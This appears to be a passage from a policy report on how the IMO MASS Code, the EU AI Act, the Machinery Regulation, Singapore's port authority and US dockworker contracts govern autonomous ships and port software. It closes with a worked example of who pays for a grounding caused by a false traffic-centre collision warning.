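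One of these questions is how people and automation should interact. Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on this, but the committee agreed that it would be more appropriate to consider them during the experience-building phase. As a result, a system that waits for the operator's consent before turning and one that turns unless the operator vetoes it could both comply with the Code. In the head-on example, only the second avoids a collision if the operator does not respond.

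The takeover experiments are small, so the evidence for detailed rules is thin and there is a case for waiting. But trying out a rule in a voluntary code carries relatively little risk, because States can correct it before it binds anyone. IMO could at least have asked owners to state what the ship does when the operator doesn't answer.

Training is another open question. The 1978 STCW convention sets international standards for seafarers' training, certificates and watchkeeping. Under paragraph 14.1.2, these standards "may be considered" by the flag State for roles in a remote centre. The working group reviewed this wording in May 2026 and kept it. Yet under paragraphs 14.2.2 and 14.4.2, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires.

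The two can be consistent if the later paragraphs set the level of skill and the first leaves open whether the convention formally applies. Even so, one flag State could require a full officer's certificate while another accepted its own course as equivalent. It is also unclear how much a seagoing qualification helps with this work, since gamers did about as well as navigators in the short simulator test by Veitch and colleagues.

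A flag State may also treat a remote centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the bridge's watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of remote centres to decide this, and wanted States to assess the question carefully during the experience-building phase. The committee kept the provision but left it optional.

The Cook Islands criticised the Code more broadly, saying that it did not take sufficient account of the human element. It also asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. The committee replied with a three-step plan for training: general provisions now, guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later. The plan addresses the skills of seafarers who stay in the industry, but not the transition for those who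 lose their jobs.

### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO (2026) plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, and agreed that IMO might have to revisit it.

The group ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work, so the committee deferred that work to its next session, along with the design of a reporting form and a data store. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the session's dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, States therefore still had no agreed form for reporting their experience.

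This leaves little time before drafting starts. Suppose 20 ships operate under the Code, each makes 100 voyages a year, and States collect good data on all 3,000 voyages over a year and a half. Even if none had a serious accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be one in 1,000 voyages, ten times the rate assumed earlier for conventional ships. The reporting form therefore needs to cover more frequent events, such as takeovers, fallback states and requests made when no operator was free.

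Fewer ships may qualify than these numbers suggest. The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The *Yara Birkeland* and the four ships in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme sail on domestic routes, and one of the four is a passenger ferry. Some of the best available experience with autonomous ships therefore falls outside the Code unless Norway and Japan choose to include it. Japan has already sent the committee information about its trials.

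Moving the date to 2036 would give States more time to collect evidence, but this would help only if they started soon. It would also let each flag State decide for four more years how much of the Code to apply. Starting data collection is more urgent than settling the final date, because IMO can still postpone a mandatory code but cannot recover logs that owners have deleted.

Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code rather than a passive reporting exercise. For human oversight, this could mean deliberately cutting the data link while a crew is on board, or giving a remote operator problems on two ships at once, and timing each takeover.

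## Rules and liability for software used ashore

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers only cargo ships and their remote operations centres, so stress-testing the Code would not test the software in a traffic centre or a container terminal. If a port authority steered an uncrewed cargo ship from its traffic centre, the desk used for steering would be a remote operations centre, but the collision alarm on the next desk would still be outside the Code.

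That alarm, like a terminal's scheduler, has to meet whatever rules a country has for ports, machines, workplaces or AI in general.

### Port software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I.

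According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the Annex III entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A VTS collision alarm would probably count as a safety component because it is meant to prevent harm, but the entry does not include vessel traffic.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* cover quays and locks but not ships. Software that recognises heavy objects on a weak quayside is high-risk, because a collapse could hurt people and damage road infrastructure. Software that links water levels to the management of locks for road traffic is also high-risk, but a system that only analyses traffic flow is not. On this reading, software that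 protects a quay wall can be high-risk if the danger is an overloaded truck, but not if it is a tanker.

For the quayside example to apply, the government must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The final guidelines may change the examples, but they can't add vessel traffic to the list. The Commission could add it through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

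A terminal's scheduler is less likely to count as high-risk, because its purpose is to save time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance don't qualify. A component can still be a safety component if its failure endangers people, which could apply to software that keeps driverless vehicles apart.

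The scheduler could also become high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III, which includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A scheduler that sends the nearest free vehicle does neither. If the terminal scores each driver and gives the difficult jobs to the fastest, the scheduler probably falls under the heading, although the danger of a collision in the yard may not have changed.

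The marine equipment directive covers equipment on board EU-flagged ships, such as radar and AIS. The directive is listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so most of the Act does not apply directly to this equipment. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards for the equipment. Because the directive covers equipment on ships, the same collision program could be subject to these standards on a bridge but not in a traffic centre.

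| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission's duty to consider AI requirements in sector rules, including those for marine equipment |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I, and new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

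A private terminal that installs a high-risk system before the new duties take effect can keep using it without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same model bought later. This means terminals don't have to replace working equipment, but it rewards those that buy early and then put off improvements.

Traffic centres already have some obligations. A 2002 EU directive requires governments to give them enough qualified staff and suitable means of monitoring ships, but it sets no limit on missed dangers or false alarms. The amended AI Act requires organisations that use any AI system to support their staff's understanding of it. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 also counts water transport as highly critical, and its list, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Sectors of high criticality*, includes shipping companies, port managers and VTS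 operators. European traffic centres therefore have clearer legal duties to protect their collision software from attackers than to measure how often it is wrong.

### Driverless machines in the yard

The Machinery Regulation applies to machines that manufacturers place on the EU market from 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement, so the term covers driverless straddle carriers.

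Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with protective devices around it, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. If it needs a supervisor, that person must receive a complete and accurate view of its movements and an alert when danger is developing. The supervisor's remote controls may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active.

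These terms are stricter than the IMO Code's for a remote operator. They are possible because a straddle carrier can usually stop safely, unlike a ship in a fairway. But the Regulation, like the Code, does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, and the data has to be available for a year after collection. The Code's minimum for ships is 30 days. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

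Auckland's geofence would probably have partly met the rule on enclosed zones. But a fence doesn't make the software reliable, and a terminal can satisfy this part of the Regulation with machines that are safe for people but too slow or unstable to be useful.

The July amendment moved machinery into Section B as well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will now be part of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements cover matters such as human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must add them by delegated act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a manufacturer can sell a new driverless carrier under the general machinery rules alone.

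### Singapore's port authority as buyer and regulator

Singapore has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary, but workplace safety law covers driverless vehicles in a terminal much as it covers other dangerous equipment. MPA licenses the terminal operators, regulates shipping in the port, runs the traffic service and is choosing that service's next software.

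This gives MPA a quick way to set standards. It could write a maximum rate of missed encounters into the purchase contract and refuse delivery if the software exceeded it, without waiting for a legislature to decide whether vessel traffic belongs on a list. But MPA would be judging a system it had chosen itself. Publishing the acceptance tests would reduce that problem, and Auckland's experience suggests the tests need to stay the same once work has begun.

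### What the dockworkers' contract allows

In ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts, some of the most detailed limits on terminal software come from a labour agreement, the *Master Contract*. The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents the dockworkers, entered into it in March 2025. It runs until 30 September 2030.

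| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals or container equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships | Banned |
| Automation or AI that performs clerical functions | Banned |
| New remotely operated gantry cranes in the yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while ship and truck work are both under way |
| Changes to the terminal operating system that alter job functions | A joint committee has to consider them |
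| Minor technology that does not affect staffing, job functions or hours | The committee's two co-chairs can approve it |

An employer that wants new technology must write to the committee and the local unions before buying it. The letter must describe the proposed staffing and the effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. The local parties have 120 days to agree. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues, and any still unresolved go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator's award is due 30 days after the arbitration ends. If everyone uses the full time, a decision takes seven months plus the length of the arbitration.

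The union can later ask for an independent audit of whether the technology complies with the agreement. A terminal that violates the agreement pays $10,000 a day into a local workers' fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The clerical ban is the hardest rule to apply. Clerical work includes preparing the plans and sequence sheets for loading a ship, so on a literal reading a terminal may not use AI to produce a stowage plan. But the same article refers optical character recognition, appointment systems and new terminal operating systems to the committee, which would make little sense if every tool that did part of a clerk's job were banned. Software that suggests a plan for a clerk to edit is probably a matter for the committee. If the clerk accepts every plan unchanged, an arbitrator might reasonably decide that the software is doing the clerical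 work.

The agreement also gives some clerks read-only access to records of who changed information in the terminal operating system. These clerks review major updates, except cybersecurity updates, with management before installation. The purpose is to protect the clerks' work, but a terminal also needs these records, among other data, to find out whether people improve the software's plans.

The union opposes automation mainly to protect jobs. In 2023 its president, Harold Daggett, called automation a major threat to dockworkers' jobs and future (S&P Global, 2023). *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) reports that the union broke off talks in November 2024 because it believed the employers' language on semi-automation would eliminate jobs. The employers wanted to handle more cargo on the same land. *Strike Averted* (Husch Blackwell) reports that the two sides presented their eventual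 deal as protecting existing jobs while allowing equipment that would create new ones and improve safety and efficiency.

Daggett said the agreement gave "full protections against automation", but press reports such as The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology* described it as a compromise. The agreement's text supports the press reports, because it allows employers to install remotely operated yard cranes and an arbitrator to approve other technology over the union's objection.

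The evidence on productivity is mixed, which weakens the case that a ban on full automation costs these ports much. The rule of one operator per crane is more likely to be expensive, since remote control saves the most labour when one person can look after several cranes. The rule also makes an operator less likely to be busy with another machine when something goes wrong. The agreement is still not a safety standard, because an employer has to describe the effects on safety but does not have to meet any particular level.

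The very different West Coast agreement recognises employers' right to introduce labour-saving devices, including "robotic-operated marine terminals", according to the employers' association, PMA. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal at Long Beach where autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced human operators. The same driverless carrier could therefore be acceptable in California and banned in Georgia, although its risks are identical in both places.

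### A wrong warning and a grounding

Neither labour agreements nor the AI Act settles who pays when a warning is wrong. Suppose a container ship is leaving port in fog. A tanker's satellite receiver is being spoofed, so its AIS transmits a false position, and the traffic centre's software predicts a collision in six minutes although the tanker is actually two miles away. The operator does not check the position against the radar and advises the container ship to turn to starboard. The master turns, and the ship leaves the channel and runs aground.

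Repairs and salvage cost €12 million, cargo damage comes to €5 million, and cleaning up spilled fuel costs €3 million. A seafarer also breaks an arm.

| Loss | Who normally pays first | Main difficulty in passing on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled fuel | Shipowner, even without fault | Proving that someone else was negligent |
| Ship | Shipowner or its insurer | The master's share of the blame |
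| Cargo | Cargo owner or its insurer | The shipowner's defence for errors in navigation |
| Injury | Seafarer's employer | Proving a defect or negligence ashore |

**The shipowner.** A court would probably put part of the blame on the ship. The operator only gave advice, so the master remained responsible for deciding whether to turn, and the ship's own radar would have shown that the tanker was elsewhere. The court might blame the ship less if the operator had given an instruction, since a master who ignores one may be breaking the law.

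The cargo owners may still recover nothing from the shipowner. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carriage by sea, excuse the carrier for the crew's errors in navigation, but not if the owner did not take proper care to make the ship seaworthy before the voyage. In the *CMA CGM Libra* case (2021), in which a ship also grounded while leaving port, the UK Supreme Court held that a defective passage plan had made the ship unseaworthy.

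The Bunkers Convention makes the shipowner liable for the spilled fuel even without fault. One exception is damage caused wholly by the negligence of an authority responsible for lights or "other navigational aids". The parallel convention on tanker oil has the same wording. Sweden's Supreme Court applied it in 1983 to the *Tsesis*, which had struck an uncharted rock in 1977, and decided that charts were navigational aids and that the State was wholly to blame. No court appears to have decided whether a VTS warning is also a navigational aid. Even if it is, a shipowner whose master had a working radar would find it difficult to prove that the authority was wholly to blame.

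**The VTS authority.** The closest precedent is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge went aground after a government lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to provide the light, but once it did and mariners relied on it, it had to take reasonable care. The same reasoning could apply to a warning service. The government is still immune from liability for policy choices, which might include which software to buy or where to set an alarm threshold, but probably not for an operator's failure to look at the radar.

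English law is less certain. In *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), a judge rejected a claim that the coastguard had misdirected a rescue at sea. More recent decisions, including *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), depend on whether a public body made matters worse or merely failed to help. A missed warning looks like a failure to help, but a false warning that sends a safe ship aground looks much more like making matters worse, so the shipowner would have a reasonable argument for liability. This distinction could give an authority that feared being sued a reason to warn less often.

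The court would also have to decide what a careful operator does with an alarm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

About 9% of alarms are true, by the earlier figure. Suppose that one false warning in 500 causes a €20 million grounding. Passing on an unchecked alarm then has an expected cost of 0.91 × 0.002 × €20 million, or about €36,000. The burden of checking is mostly the delay. If a half-minute delay turns one true alarm in 1,000 into a €50 million collision, the burden is 0.09 × 0.001 × €50 million, or €4,500. With these invented numbers, the operator should have checked. If only 30 seconds were left, the operator should have passed the alarm on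 unchecked. A court would therefore have to judge the operator by the time available, not by what the radar later showed.

A government that contracts the work out may still be liable for mistakes, as a case from aviation suggests. After the Überlingen collision, a German court held in 2006 that Germany was liable to one of the airlines for mistakes by air traffic control, although a Swiss company employed the controller.

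The VTS authority can sue the software supplier under its purchase contract, which may cap the supplier's liability. For example, if a court puts 60% of the blame on the ship and 40% on the authority, the shipowner recovers €4.8 million of its €12 million loss. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at €1 million, the authority bears at least €3.8 million of the €4.8 million, even if the software was the main cause.

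The shipowner has no contract with the supplier, so it would have to prove negligence. In a comparable English case, the *Nicholas H* (1995), the House of Lords held that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to sail. But Spanish courts ordered Honeywell and ACSS, which made the on-board warning system in the Überlingen aircraft, to compensate victims' families. A supplier therefore can't assume that the presence of a human decision-maker will protect it.

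Injured seafarers may soon have the easiest claim. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. A court may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not help shipowners, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. The Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

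All these claims depend on reconstructing what the software displayed and why. If the centre recorded only radar and radio, the court would hear the operator tell the ship to turn, but might have no record of the alarm that prompted the call. The court could then blame the operator for the software's error. Traffic centres should therefore store each alert with the data and software version that produced it, even where no law requires them to.
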